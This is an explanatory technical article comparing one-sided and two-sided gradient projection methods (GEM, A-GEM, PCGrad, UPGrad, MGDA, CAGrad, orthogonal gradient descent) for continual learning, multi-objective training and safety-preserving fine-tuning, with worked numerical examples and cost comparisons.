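# One-sided and two-sided gradient projection: blocking only harmful updates, or removing a whole direction

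## What is a gradient projection constraint, and when is it one-sided or two-sided?

A gradient projection constraint modifies a neural network's training updates so that learning one thing does less damage to another. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in many small steps. A step that improves the network at its current task can make it worse at a task it learned earlier, or strengthen a behavior that its developers do not want. Projection methods calculate how much of a proposed step lies along a protected direction and can subtract that part before updating the parameters. A one-sided method subtracts it only when the step would do harm, while a two-sided method always subtracts it, even when the step would have helped.

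The idea comes from research on networks that learn several tasks, either in sequence or together. More recent work applies it to fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model further for a narrower purpose. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, called their version "gradient surgery", a name that fits any method that edits gradients before the optimizer uses them to update the parameters.

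### What a small step does to everything else

Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does its task. The gradient of the loss has one entry per parameter and points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Ordinary gradient descent moves the parameters by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the current task's loss and the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the step size. A projection method moves them by −ηu instead, where u is an edited version of g.

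Now take some other quantity P that depends on the same parameters, and let a be its gradient, the reference gradient. For a small step,

change in P ≈ −η a·u

where a·u is the inner product: multiply the matching entries of the two vectors and add up the results. It is positive when the vectors point broadly the same way, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they point apart. Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, derive the estimate as a first-order Taylor expansion, whose error shrinks with the square of η. A step with positive a·u lowers P, and one with negative a·u raises it. The task obeys the same arithmetic, so its loss changes by about −η g·u. Two gradients conflict when a·g is negative, because the unedited step then improves the task and raises P.

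In every use of gradient projection, we can define P so that an increase is harmful. When a model learns tasks in sequence, P is the loss on an old task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, estimated the gradient of P from a small store of old examples. When a developer trains for two objectives at once, P is the loss on the other objective. In fine-tuning, P can be a safety loss, as in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), or a score for an unwanted trait. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, build such a score from the weights. They run a trial fine-tune, find the dominant direction in which it changed each weight matrix, and assume that this direction carries the unintended trait, such as a malicious persona or a political slant. The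 score measures how far the matrix extends along that direction.

Some researchers instead measure something desirable, whose gradient has the opposite sign. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a harmful prompt and compares two logits, the raw scores the model assigns to possible next words. Its safety score is the logit for opening the reply with "I", a typical start to a refusal, minus the logit for "Sure". This score should not fall, so a is minus its gradient. GradShield then uses the inner product to discard harmful training examples and leaves the gradients of the rest unchanged. *MCPDisCo* (2026), a method for tuning AI agents, climbs the gradients of two rewards, whereas most methods descend the gradients of two losses. Reversing both vectors leaves their inner product unchanged, so a negative value still marks a conflict.

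### Two closest-gradient problems

Both designs look for the edited gradient u that lies closest to g. They differ in which values of u they allow.

- One-sided: minimize ½‖u − g‖² subject to a·u ≥ 0
- Two-sided: minimize ½‖u − g‖² subject to a·u = 0

The vectors at right angles to a form a hyperplane through the origin, with one dimension fewer than the full space: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three. The hyperplane divides the space into two half-spaces. Every u on the same side as a gives a step that lowers P, and every u on the other side gives a step that raises it. A one-sided constraint allows the whole safe half-space, including the hyperplane, while a two-sided constraint allows only the hyperplane.

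The solutions take a few lines of algebra. Changing g in a direction perpendicular to a would add distance without altering a·u, so the best edit has the form u = g + λa for some number λ. Then a·u = a·g + λ‖a‖², which is zero when λ = −(a·g)/‖a‖². That gives the two-sided rule:

u = g − (a·g / ‖a‖²) a

The one-sided rule uses the same formula when a·g < 0 and leaves u = g when a·g ≥ 0. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) derive the one-sided formula using a Lagrange multiplier in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*. Both formulas also apply outside neural networks, and Vandenberghe (2016) lists them among the standard projections of convex optimization in *The proximal mapping*.

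Doubling the length of a changes neither result. Reversing a changes only the one-sided result, so a two-sided method requires only the line along which harm lies, while a one-sided method also requires the direction along that line that is worse. Under both rules g·u equals ‖u‖², which is never negative, so to first order the task loss cannot rise. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) prove this for the two-sided case in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. However, u is zero whenever g lies entirely along the direction that the method removes, and the model then learns nothing from that step.

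The threshold need not be zero. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tune language models under the constraint a·u ≥ κP, where κ is a positive constant and P compares the rate of safety regressions with an allowed rate. P is negative while the model is inside the limit. An update may raise P a little if the model is well inside the limit, but must lower P if the model is outside it. They set κ to 1/η, so the constraint requires that, to first order, P be at most zero after the step.

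### A worked example

Suppose a network has only two parameters and a = (1, 0), so P rises when the first parameter grows. The task gradient (−3, 4) conflicts with a, while (3, 4) agrees with it.

| Task gradient g | Rule | Edited gradient u | Change in task loss | Change in P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4), conflicting | no edit | (−3, 4) | −25η | +3η |
| (−3, 4), conflicting | one-sided | (0, 4) | −16η | 0 |
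| (−3, 4), conflicting | two-sided | (0, 4) | −16η | 0 |
| (3, 4), agreeing | no edit | (3, 4) | −25η | −3η |
| (3, 4), agreeing | one-sided | (3, 4) | −25η | −3η |
| (3, 4), agreeing | two-sided | (0, 4) | −16η | 0 |

For the conflicting gradient, both designs give up 36% of the task's first-order progress and keep P level. They differ only when the gradients agree. The one-sided rule then changes nothing, so both the task and P improve. The two-sided rule again gives up 36% of the task's first-order progress, and P stays level instead of improving.

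If P is a score for an unwanted behavior, a two-sided rule blocks updates that would weaken the behavior as well as those that would strengthen it. There can be reasons to accept this drawback. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose an equality constraint because the pretrained model may rely on the same direction for legitimate work, and they want fine-tuning to add nothing along it without erasing what is already there. Farajtabar and colleagues protect the network's outputs on old examples, where a change in either direction can make a correct output wrong. Whether such a reason applies depends on what P measures, so it has to be argued case by case.

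The difference also builds up over many steps. Suppose noise in the training data makes the two gradients of the example alternate. Without any edit, the rises and falls in P cancel. The two-sided rule holds P level at every step. The one-sided rule removes the rises and keeps the falls, so P drifts down by 3η every two steps, though no reduction was intended.

The edit removes a share of first-order task progress equal to the square of the cosine between the two gradients. That share is 0.6² = 0.36 in the example, and it falls to 1% at a cosine of 0.1. Removing a single protected direction that is nearly at right angles to the task gradient therefore loses little task progress under either rule.

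All these figures are first-order estimates, and curvature adds to them. Let P = x + y², where x and y are the two parameters, and start from x = y = 0. The gradient of P there is (1, 0), as before. The edited step −η(0, 4) leaves x unchanged but moves y, so P rises by 16η². With η = 0.01, the rise is 0.0016, against 0.0316 for the unedited conflicting step, so projection prevents about 95% of it. With η = 0.1, projection prevents only about 65% (0.16 against 0.46). Farajtabar and colleagues found that large learning rates degrade their method, and they trained at 0.001. *MCPDisCo* similarly warns that the projection identities describe local geometry and do not guarantee improvement over real optimizer steps. Training also estimates both gradients from small batches of data, which adds noise. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest tightening the constraint by a small buffer to absorb such errors.

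### Forgetting, plasticity and backward transfer

In continual learning, a model trains on tasks one after another with little or no access to the earlier data. Later training can lower the model's performance on earlier tasks, which is called forgetting. Chaudhry and colleagues measure forgetting on an old task as the model's best previous accuracy on that task minus its current accuracy.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced a related measure, backward transfer, which can also show gains. It is the accuracy on an earlier task at the end of all training minus the accuracy just after the model learned that task, averaged over all earlier tasks. If a network scored 90% on a task just after learning it and 84% at the end, its backward transfer on that task is −6 points. If it ended at 93%, the figure is +3. To first order, a step lowers an old task's loss only if a·u is above zero, and a two-sided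 constraint rules out such steps. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato chose inequality constraints for this reason, arguing that holding old predictions fixed would make positive backward transfer impossible.

Plasticity is the model's remaining ability to learn new tasks, and protecting old tasks tends to use it up. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, point out that two-sided methods confine each new task to a smaller subspace than the last and give up the chance to improve old tasks. A good retention score therefore means little on its own. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that appeared stable because it had lost its plasticity, with backward transfer close to zero and accuracy close to chance. Standard measures can also overstate forgetting. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning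 with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) notes that a model whose accuracy on an old task has dropped may regain it after a few examples, which these measures do not capture.

The same two measurements apply to an unwanted behavior: how much the behavior grew during training and how much of the task the model learned. Both are needed because a method that freezes the model prevents the behavior from growing at all, but also prevents the model from learning the task.

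In multi-objective training, the model learns several things at once, with data available for all of them. The survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025) gives multitask learning, fairness and language model alignment as examples. No objective was learned before the others, so each gradient can serve as the reference for the rest. Yu and colleagues edit only conflicting gradients so that tasks can still help each other.

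How much the choice of design matters therefore depends on how often gradients conflict. *PiKE* (2025) reports that conflicts are common in vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where task gradients are mostly aligned or close to orthogonal. In that setting, a one-sided rule would seldom act, while a two-sided rule would act at almost every step, removing little where the gradients are nearly orthogonal and a lot where they are aligned. But this finding is for ordinary mixtures of training tasks, and a dataset that teaches something harmful may well conflict with a safety objective much more often.

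### Editing the gradient or adding a penalty

A more familiar way to protect P is to train on the task loss plus λP, where λ is a weight the developer picks. The gradient is then g + λa. In the worked example, a weight of 1 turns the conflicting gradient (−3, 4) into (−2, 4), and P still rises by 2η. A weight of 3 gives (0, 4), the same as projection. A weight of 5 gives (2, 4), which lowers P by 2η but cuts the task's progress to 10η.

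Projection has the same form, g + λa, but recomputes λ at every step. On the conflicting gradient, the one-sided and two-sided rules both set λ to 3. On the agreeing gradient (3, 4), the one-sided rule sets λ to 0 and the two-sided rule sets it to −3. A negative weight acts as a reward for P, here just large enough to cancel the fall that the task gradient would have produced. A fixed penalty of 3 instead gives (6, 4), which doubles the fall. Penalties therefore keep pushing against the unwanted quantity even when there is no conflict, which neither projection rule does. Someone also has to choose the penalty's weight, and Entesari and Fazlyab count the absence of a hand-tuned weight among the advantages of their constraint.

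A penalty also changes where training is heading, because the minimum of the combined loss is generally a compromise between the task and P. Projection leaves the loss and its minima unchanged but alters the path training takes. Hess and colleagues describe this as the difference between what to optimize and how to optimize it. Training can still stop early, because the edited gradient is zero wherever g points exactly opposite to a, however high the task loss is. Yu and colleagues' convergence theorem for two convex losses allows for such a stopping point, though they expect small-batch noise to make it unlikely in practice.

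Hess and colleagues found evidence that the optimization path matters. They trained a network on five image-classification tasks in sequence, and at each new task gave it all the data from every task so far, so it trained on the exact joint loss that penalties only approximate. Accuracy on the first task still dropped severely whenever a new task began, a temporary drop known as the stability gap. They proposed combining the two approaches by using projection to optimize a loss that already includes the old tasks. In pre-registered experiments, they paired one-sided projection with replay, which mixes stored old examples into the training data, and found no clear and consistent benefit.

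## How do methods that clip only the conflicting part of a gradient work?

With one reference gradient, the one-sided rule is a single formula, but many uses involve several reference gradients. For example, a network that has learned ten tasks has ten old losses to protect, each with its own gradient aₖ. An edited gradient u is then safe, to first order, only if aₖ·u ≥ 0 for every k. Each inequality allows a half-space, and the half-spaces overlap in a cone with its tip at zero, which Singh and colleagues call the feasibility cone. The more the reference gradients conflict, the narrower the cone. In the extreme, it contains only zero, and then any small step raises at least one protected loss.

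GEM, the earliest of these methods, finds the exact point in the cone nearest to the gradient. Some later methods approximate this point to run faster, and others no longer distinguish the current task from protected ones.

### One inequality for every old task

Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) stores a few examples from each task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide a fixed memory budget equally among the tasks and keep the last examples of each. They use these examples only to estimate the old tasks' losses and gradients, because a network trained directly on so few examples would overfit.

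The goal is to keep each old loss no higher than it was when the network finished the previous task. To avoid keeping the old network for comparison, GEM instead requires that no old loss rise at any step. This is stricter because the original goal would let an old loss that has fallen climb back to its earlier level.

Each training step runs as follows:

1. Compute the task gradient g on the current batch.
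2. Compute aₖ for every old task k from its stored examples.
3. If aₖ·g ≥ 0 for every k, use g unchanged.
4. Otherwise, replace g with the closest u that satisfies aₖ·u ≥ 0 for every k.

Step 4 is a quadratic program, which means minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints. It has one unknown per network parameter, about 1.1 million in the network that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. They solve an equivalent problem instead, the dual, which has one unknown per old task and so at most 19 in their 20-task experiments. The dual is so small because the best edit only ever adds multiples of the reference gradients:

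u = g + v₁a₁ + v₂a₂ + …, with every vₖ ≥ 0

If A is the matrix whose rows are the reference gradients, the weights v minimize ½vᵀAAᵀv + (Ag)ᵀv. This expression differs from half the squared length of u only by a constant, so GEM finds the shortest vector obtainable by adding nonnegative multiples of the reference gradients to g. (The paper defines A with a minus sign, but the formulas hold only without it.)

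Suppose two old tasks have a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), and the task gradient is g = (−1, −1). The inner products are a₁·g = −1 and a₂·g = 0.2, so g conflicts with the first old task and agrees slightly with the second. The cone is the wedge between the directions (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and g makes an obtuse angle with every direction in it. Solving the dual gives v₁ = 7/3 and v₂ = 5/3, so u is zero and the network's parameters do not change. The second old task gets a positive weight even though g did not conflict with it, because adding a₁ to g creates a conflict with a₂.

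An exact projection often ends on the boundary of the cone, where some old losses stay level. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found that adding a small constant γ to every vₖ favors updates that improve old tasks. With a single reference gradient a = (1, 0) and g = (−3, 4), the projection is (0, 4). Setting γ = 0.5 moves it to (0.5, 4), so the protected loss falls by 0.5η instead of staying level. This in effect adds a fixed penalty of weight γ to the projection. With several old tasks, the term added for one task may harm another. If a₁ = (1, 0) and a₂ = (−1.6, 1.2), adding γ(a₁ + a₂) = γ(−0.6, 1.2) raises the first old loss.

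### Averaging the old tasks into one constraint

GEM needs a gradient for every old task at every step. A-GEM (Averaged GEM) replaces these with one reference gradient, which it computes on a random batch of stored examples from all old tasks. This leaves a single constraint, so the one-sided formula gives the edit directly and A-GEM does not need to solve a quadratic program.

This protects the average old loss, but the loss on an individual old task can still rise. In the example above, the average of a₁ and a₂ is a = (0.1, 0.3), and a·g = −0.4. A-GEM's edit gives u = (−0.6, 0.2). The average old loss then stays level, but the first old loss rises by 0.6η while the second falls by 0.6η. The current task's loss falls by 0.4η, whereas GEM would have made no progress on it.

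Chaudhry and colleagues write that GEM gives a better guarantee against the worst forgetting on any one task, while A-GEM gives a better guarantee for average accuracy, since GEM may block a step that would have lowered the average loss. Their measurements agreed, most clearly on the stored examples. The better choice depends on what is being protected. If the protected quantities are scores for several unwanted behaviors, an averaged constraint lets one behavior grow as long as the others shrink enough to compensate. A-GEM also gives the least protection to tasks with small gradients, because they contribute little to the average.

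Both guarantees depend on the stored examples. If these represent an old task poorly, the estimated gradient for that task may not conflict with g even though the true gradient does.

### Clipping tasks against each other

GEM and A-GEM train the network on the current task and use old tasks only to restrict its updates. In multitask training, the network learns all tasks at once, so PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), by Yu and colleagues, applies the one-sided rule to each task's gradient in turn. For each task i, PCGrad copies gᵢ and goes through the other tasks in random order. Whenever the copy conflicts with another task's original gradient gⱼ, PCGrad removes the copy's component along gⱼ. It then adds up the clipped copies for all tasks and passes the sum to the optimizer.

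With two tasks, clipping each gradient against the other raises neither loss to first order. Suppose g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4). Clipping g₂ against g₁ gives (0, 4), and clipping g₁ against g₂ gives (0.64, 0.48). Each clipped gradient is perpendicular to the other task's gradient, so it has no first-order effect on that task's loss. The sum is (0.64, 4.48), and a descent step of size η lowers the first loss by 0.64η and the second by 16η, to first order. If the first task were only a constraint, as in A-GEM, the edited gradient would be (0, 4), which would lower the second loss by the same 16η and leave the first unchanged.

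Yu and colleagues prove that, for two convex, differentiable losses, training converges either to the minimum of the summed loss or to a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The proof assumes that the gradient of the summed loss is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes at a bounded rate, and that the step size η is at most 1/L. Under these assumptions, when the gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict at an angle φ, one step lowers the summed loss by at least ½η(1 − cos²φ)‖g₁ + g₂‖².

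That second outcome can occur at many points. A point is Pareto optimal if no loss can fall further without another rising. With two tasks, the gradients at such a point are exactly opposite unless one of them is zero, and when they are opposite, PCGrad's update is zero. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a two-parameter example, where PCGrad stopped at whichever point of the Pareto-optimal set it reached first. Even if small-batch noise keeps the gradients from being exactly opposite, the guaranteed progress shrinks as their cosine nears −1. At a cosine of −0.9, the factor 1 − cos²φ is only 0.19.

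For more than two tasks, their result also assumes that the clipped sum stays within 60 degrees of the original sum. They describe the bad stopping point as one where every pair of gradients is exactly opposite, which is impossible for three nonzero vectors. But the clipped sum can be zero in other cases. With one parameter and gradients of 1, −1 and −1, every gradient clips to zero, although the original sum is −1. For two non-convex losses, they show that training approaches a stationary point of the sum if the cosine between the two gradients stays bounded away from −1.

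### Why clipping in turn is not projection

Clipping against one gradient can undo the effect of clipping against another. In the earlier example, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.8, 0.6) and g = (−1, −1). The inner product of g and a₁ is −1, so clipping against a₁ first adds a₁ to g, which gives (0, −1). This vector conflicts with a₂ because their inner product is −0.6, so the rule adds 0.6a₂, which gives (−0.48, −0.64). The result conflicts with a₁ again, since their inner product is −0.48.

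The opposite order also fails. Clipping against a₂ first changes nothing, because g agrees with a₂, and clipping against a₁ then gives (0, −1). The unedited step would have lowered the second old loss by 0.2η, but the clipped step raises it by 0.6η.

| Edit | u | Current loss | Old loss 1 | Old loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (−1, −1) | −2η | +η | −0.2η |
| clip against a₁, then a₂ | (−0.48, −0.64) | −1.12η | +0.48η | 0 |
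| clip against a₂, then a₁ | (0, −1) | −η | 0 | +0.6η |
| A-GEM | (−0.6, 0.2) | −0.4η | +0.6η | −0.6η |
| exact projection (GEM) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

PCGrad makes only one pass, though repeating it would help. Here each further round multiplies the vector by 0.64, so it shrinks toward the exact answer of zero. In general, repeated clipping approaches some point in the cone, though not always the one closest to g.

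Quinton and Rey (2024), in *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an example in which the whole PCGrad update always raises at least one task's loss. Three tasks have gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1), and the only vector that conflicts with none of them is zero. Depending on the random order, PCGrad returns (0.4, 0.2), (0.8, 0.2), (0.4, −0.2) or (0.8, −0.2). The mean of these four updates, (0.6, 0), raises the third task's loss, so averaging over the orders does not solve the problem. The third gradient clips to zero in either order, so that task influences the update only through the clipping of the other two gradients.

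This matters when a developer protects several quantities, or several samples of the same behavior, one after another. It doesn't affect a method with a single reference gradient, because clipping and exact projection are then the same operation.

### Projecting every gradient exactly

Quinton and Rey's own method, UPGrad (unconflicting projection of gradients), treats tasks equally, as PCGrad does, but replaces pairwise clipping with an exact projection of each task's gradient onto the cone of vectors that conflict with none of the gradients. It then averages the projected gradients. The average also lies in this cone, so the final update conflicts with no task.

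The calculation resembles GEM's dual problem. For task i, UPGrad finds the shortest weighted sum of all the gradients in which gᵢ has a weight of at least 1 and the others have weights of at least 0. With m tasks, UPGrad solves m quadratic programs, each with m unknowns. When no gradients conflict, UPGrad reduces to the plain average. With two tasks, PCGrad's sum is twice UPGrad's average, so the two methods differ only in step length.

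A simpler alternative, which Quinton and Rey call DualProj, is to average the gradients first and apply GEM's projection to the average. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), the average is (−1, 2) and its projection is (0, 2), so the first task makes no progress. UPGrad gives (0.32, 2.24). Both methods lower the second loss by 8η, but UPGrad also lowers the first by 0.32η. Under UPGrad, each task's contribution is proportional to the length of its gradient, so a task with a large gradient cannot cancel the contribution of a task with a small one.

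For smooth convex losses, Quinton and Rey prove that UPGrad converges to the Pareto front, the set of loss values at Pareto-optimal points, provided the weights stay bounded and the front is compact. The theorem does not determine where on the front training ends. A developer who cares more about one objective can give its projected gradient a larger weight in the average, and the update still does not conflict with any task.

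### Looking for a direction that lowers every loss

The methods so far start from a gradient and repair it. MGDA, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm that Désidéri introduced in 2012, starts from the goal of lowering all the losses at once. As *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) sets out, it chooses the direction with the best worst-case improvement, subject to a cost on the step's length. The dual problem is again to find a shortest vector, this time among the weighted averages of the gradients:

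minimize ‖λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ‖², with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and λ₁ + … + λₘ = 1

If the shortest average u is not zero, then gᵢ·u ≥ ‖u‖² for every task, and a small step lowers every loss by at least about η‖u‖². If u is zero, the gradients balance each other and the algorithm stops at what is called a Pareto stationary point.

MGDA tends to give small gradients too much influence. For g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 4), the weights are 7/8 and 1/8 and the update is (0.5, 0.5). Both losses fall by 0.5η, whereas UPGrad lowers the second by 8η. If one gradient reaches zero, so does the update, and training stops for all tasks. Quinton and Rey illustrate this with the losses x² and y². Only the origin is Pareto optimal, but MGDA can stop anywhere on either axis, where one loss is at its minimum and the other may still be large. *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) explains that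 with small batches, using the same noisy gradients to choose the weights and to take the step introduces a bias, which can prevent MGDA from converging.

CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) keeps the search close to the average gradient g₀. Liu and colleagues choose the u with the best worst-case improvement among those satisfying

‖u − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖

where c is a number the developer sets. At c = 0 the method is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and as c grows its direction approaches MGDA's. For any c below 1, u stays close enough to g₀ that a sufficiently small step lowers the average loss unless g₀ is zero. CAGrad therefore converges to a stationary point of the average loss, whereas MGDA and PCGrad may stop elsewhere on the Pareto set.

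The price is that CAGrad does not always remove the conflict. The table shows all these updates on the same two gradients.

| Method | u | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| average gradient | (−1, 2) | +η | −11η |
| DualProj | (0, 2) | 0 | −8η |
| UPGrad | (0.32, 2.24) | −0.32η | −8η |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | −0.64η | −16η |
| MGDA | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.5η | −0.5η |
| CAGrad, c = 0.4 | (−0.11, 2) | +0.11η | −8.3η |
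| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.12, 2) | −0.12η | −7.6η |

At c = 0.4, the allowed region does not quite reach the cone, and the first loss still rises. Quinton and Rey show that this happens for some gradients at every c below 1. CAGrad thus suits a developer who wants to minimize the average loss and limit damage during training, but it is a poor fit for a quantity that must not rise.

All of these properties apply to the edited gradient, u. Yu and colleagues pass u to standard optimizers such as Adam, which combine it with earlier gradients and rescale it separately for each parameter. The resulting update may therefore conflict with a task even when u does not.

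### Memory and computation per step

Calculating separate gradients accounts for most of the computation. Ordinary training on several losses can add them first, so it needs only one backward pass, the calculation that produces a gradient. GEM needs one gradient for the current task and one for every old task, which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identify as its bottleneck. It must also hold the old gradients in memory. With 19 old tasks, that is about 21 million numbers for their CIFAR-100 network, but it would be 133 billion for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

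A-GEM computes two gradients per step, regardless of the number of earlier tasks. Chaudhry and colleagues found that it ran about 100 times faster than GEM and used about a tenth of the memory. It also has to change the gradient less often. As tasks accumulated, GEM's constraints were violated at almost every step, while A-GEM's violation rate leveled off much lower. The extra gradient can still take more computation than the ordinary one, since Chaudhry and colleagues trained on batches of 10 examples but used reference batches of 128 to 1,300.

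PCGrad, UPGrad and CAGrad normally need a gradient for every task. Liu and colleagues reduce this computation for CAGrad by computing separate gradients for only a random subset of tasks and treating the rest as a group, which preserves CAGrad's convergence guarantee. For MGDA, *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018) replaces the exact objective with an upper bound that requires only a single backward pass.

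Quinton and Rey's shortcut reduces memory use. Their method, like most of the others here, builds u as a weighted sum of gradients, with weights that depend only on the inner products between those gradients. A program can add up the inner products layer by layer, discarding each layer's gradients as it goes, and then run one backward pass on the weighted sum of the losses. They tested this on small image classifiers, treating each of the 32 examples in a batch as a separate task. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, peak memory fell from 619 MB to 75 MB, compared with 45 MB for ordinary training. The times per pass through the training data were as follows:

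| Method | Storing all gradients (s) | Inner products only (s) |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 0.44 | – |
| average of separate gradients | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| DualProj | 1.69 | 1.02 |
| UPGrad | 1.78 | 1.12 |
| CAGrad | 2.02 | 1.35 |
| PCGrad | 2.89 | 2.22 |
| MGDA | 3.95 | 3.31 |

Computing 32 separate gradients nearly quadrupled the time, even before any of them were edited. Exact projection added little to this, and UPGrad was faster than PCGrad's supposedly simpler clipping, which processes up to 992 ordered pairs of gradients. These rankings depend partly on the implementation and may change with more tasks, because the worst-case computation for UPGrad's quadratic programs grows with the fifth power of the number of tasks.

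For a single protected quantity, such as one safety loss during fine-tuning, most of these differences disappear. The one-sided rule then needs one extra gradient, enough memory to hold it, and two inner products per step.

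## How do methods that remove a whole direction from the gradient work?

GEM and A-GEM keep old examples to recompute the reference gradient at every step. A two-sided rule needs only the line along which harm can occur. It can compute that line once, when the network finishes a task, then store its direction and discard the task's data.

With several protected directions, the edited gradient u must be at right angles to all of them, and so to every weighted sum of them. The method therefore protects the whole subspace that they span. If v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace, the closest allowed gradient is

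u = g − (v₁·g)v₁ − … − (vₖ·g)vₖ

or u = (I − MMᵀ)g, where M is the matrix whose columns are the vᵢ and I is the identity matrix. This takes no quadratic program, because equality constraints do not switch on and off.

The methods differ mainly in the directions they store. Orthogonal gradient descent stores gradients of the network's outputs, each with one entry per parameter. A second family stores, for each layer, the directions of that layer's inputs, which are much shorter vectors.

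### Protecting outputs one example at a time

A classifier produces one logit per class for each example. Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), by Farajtabar and colleagues, protects these logits. Moving the parameters along a logit's gradient, forward or backward, changes the logit fastest, and moving at right angles to it leaves the logit unchanged to first order. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Train on the first task without any constraint.
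2. For a sample of its training examples, compute the gradient of the correct class's logit.
3. Subtract from each gradient its components along the vectors already in memory, and store what remains.
4. On the next task, subtract from g its component along every stored vector before each update.
5. After each task, repeat steps 2 and 3 and keep the earlier vectors.

Step 3 is the Gram-Schmidt procedure, which makes the stored vectors perpendicular to each other. Without it, removing one component could bring back another, as happened when clipping was applied in turn. Suppose two output gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), and g = (−1, −1, 2). Removing the component along the first vector and then the second gives (−0.48, −0.64, 2), which again has a component along the first. Gram-Schmidt replaces the second vector with (0, 0.6, 0), and a single pass in either order then gives the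 exact answer, (0, 0, 2).

Farajtabar and colleagues also tried storing the gradients of all logits, or of their average, but storing the gradient of the correct class's logit worked slightly better. They kept 200 gradients per task for a network with about 90,000 parameters, which is 18 million numbers per task. Keeping 200 gradients for a language model with 7 billion parameters would take 1.4 trillion numbers per task. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all the gradients prohibitive in deep learning.

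OGD stores logit gradients because loss gradients shrink as the network learns. For the usual classification loss, the gradient on one example is

∇L = (p₁ − y₁)∇f₁ + (p₂ − y₂)∇f₂ + …

where fⱼ is the logit for class j, pⱼ is the probability the network assigns to that class, and yⱼ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 99%, that class's logit gradient enters with a weight of only −0.01. On a perfectly fitted example the loss gradient is zero, and a one-sided constraint built from it would allow any step. The logit gradients keep their length and still identify the parameter changes that would disturb the prediction.

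A perfect fit also explains why the sign of a change in an old output means little. Suppose an old output f equals its target y and the loss is ½(f − y)². Raising or lowering the output by 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss. Classification is less symmetrical, since raising only the correct class's logit would lower the loss. But the same step also moves the other logits, and the loss depends on the differences between logits, so a rise in one logit doesn't determine whether the step lowers the loss.

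### What the no-forgetting guarantee assumes

OGD computes its stored gradients at the end of each task and goes on using them while the parameters change. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that later training stays close enough to the old parameters for the gradients to remain nearly correct. Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, study a setting in which they remain exactly correct. They assume that the network is linear in its parameters w around their initial values w₀:

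f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

If an example's output gradient is the same at every value of the weights w, any number of updates perpendicular to that gradient leave the output on that example exactly unchanged. Very wide networks approach this behavior, which is known as the neural-tangent-kernel regime. The kernel consists of the inner products between the output gradients of different examples, and in the limit of infinite width it stays constant during training.

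Their theorem follows from this. After any number of later tasks, the network gives the same output on an old training example as it did at the end of that example's task, provided the example's gradient is in memory. Covering every old training example therefore requires unlimited memory. The theorem also doesn't cover new inputs from an old task. For those, they prove a separate, probabilistic bound on the loss.

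Under the memory assumption, a finite network can run out of directions in which to learn. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images, so protecting one logit on each takes up to 60,000 directions. In the network of about 90,000 parameters, two such tasks could fill the parameter space. The guarantee is useful only when parameters greatly outnumber the old examples to protect.

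Abbana Bennani and colleagues tested how much stale gradients matter with OGD+, a variant of OGD that keeps some old examples and adds freshly computed gradients for them at the end of each task. OGD+ forgot less than OGD on the two benchmarks with the fewest parameters per example, with no clear difference on the other two. Both methods still forgot on all four, so refreshing the gradients between tasks was not enough to prevent forgetting. OGD+ also loses OGD's advantage of being able to discard old data.

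### Protecting the inputs to each layer

A linear layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output Wx. If training changes the matrix by ΔW, the output on an old input x changes by ΔW x. The output stays the same whenever ΔW x = 0, which means every row of ΔW is at right angles to x.

Gradient projection can guarantee this because a layer's gradient consists of its inputs. For one example, the gradient with respect to W is

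G = δxᵀ

where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Every row of G is a multiple of x, and over a batch every row is a weighted sum of the batch's inputs. Let the columns of M now be perpendicular unit vectors that span the old inputs. The method replaces G with G(I − MMᵀ). Any old input x in that span satisfies MMᵀx = x, so

G(I − MMᵀ)x = G(x − x) = 0

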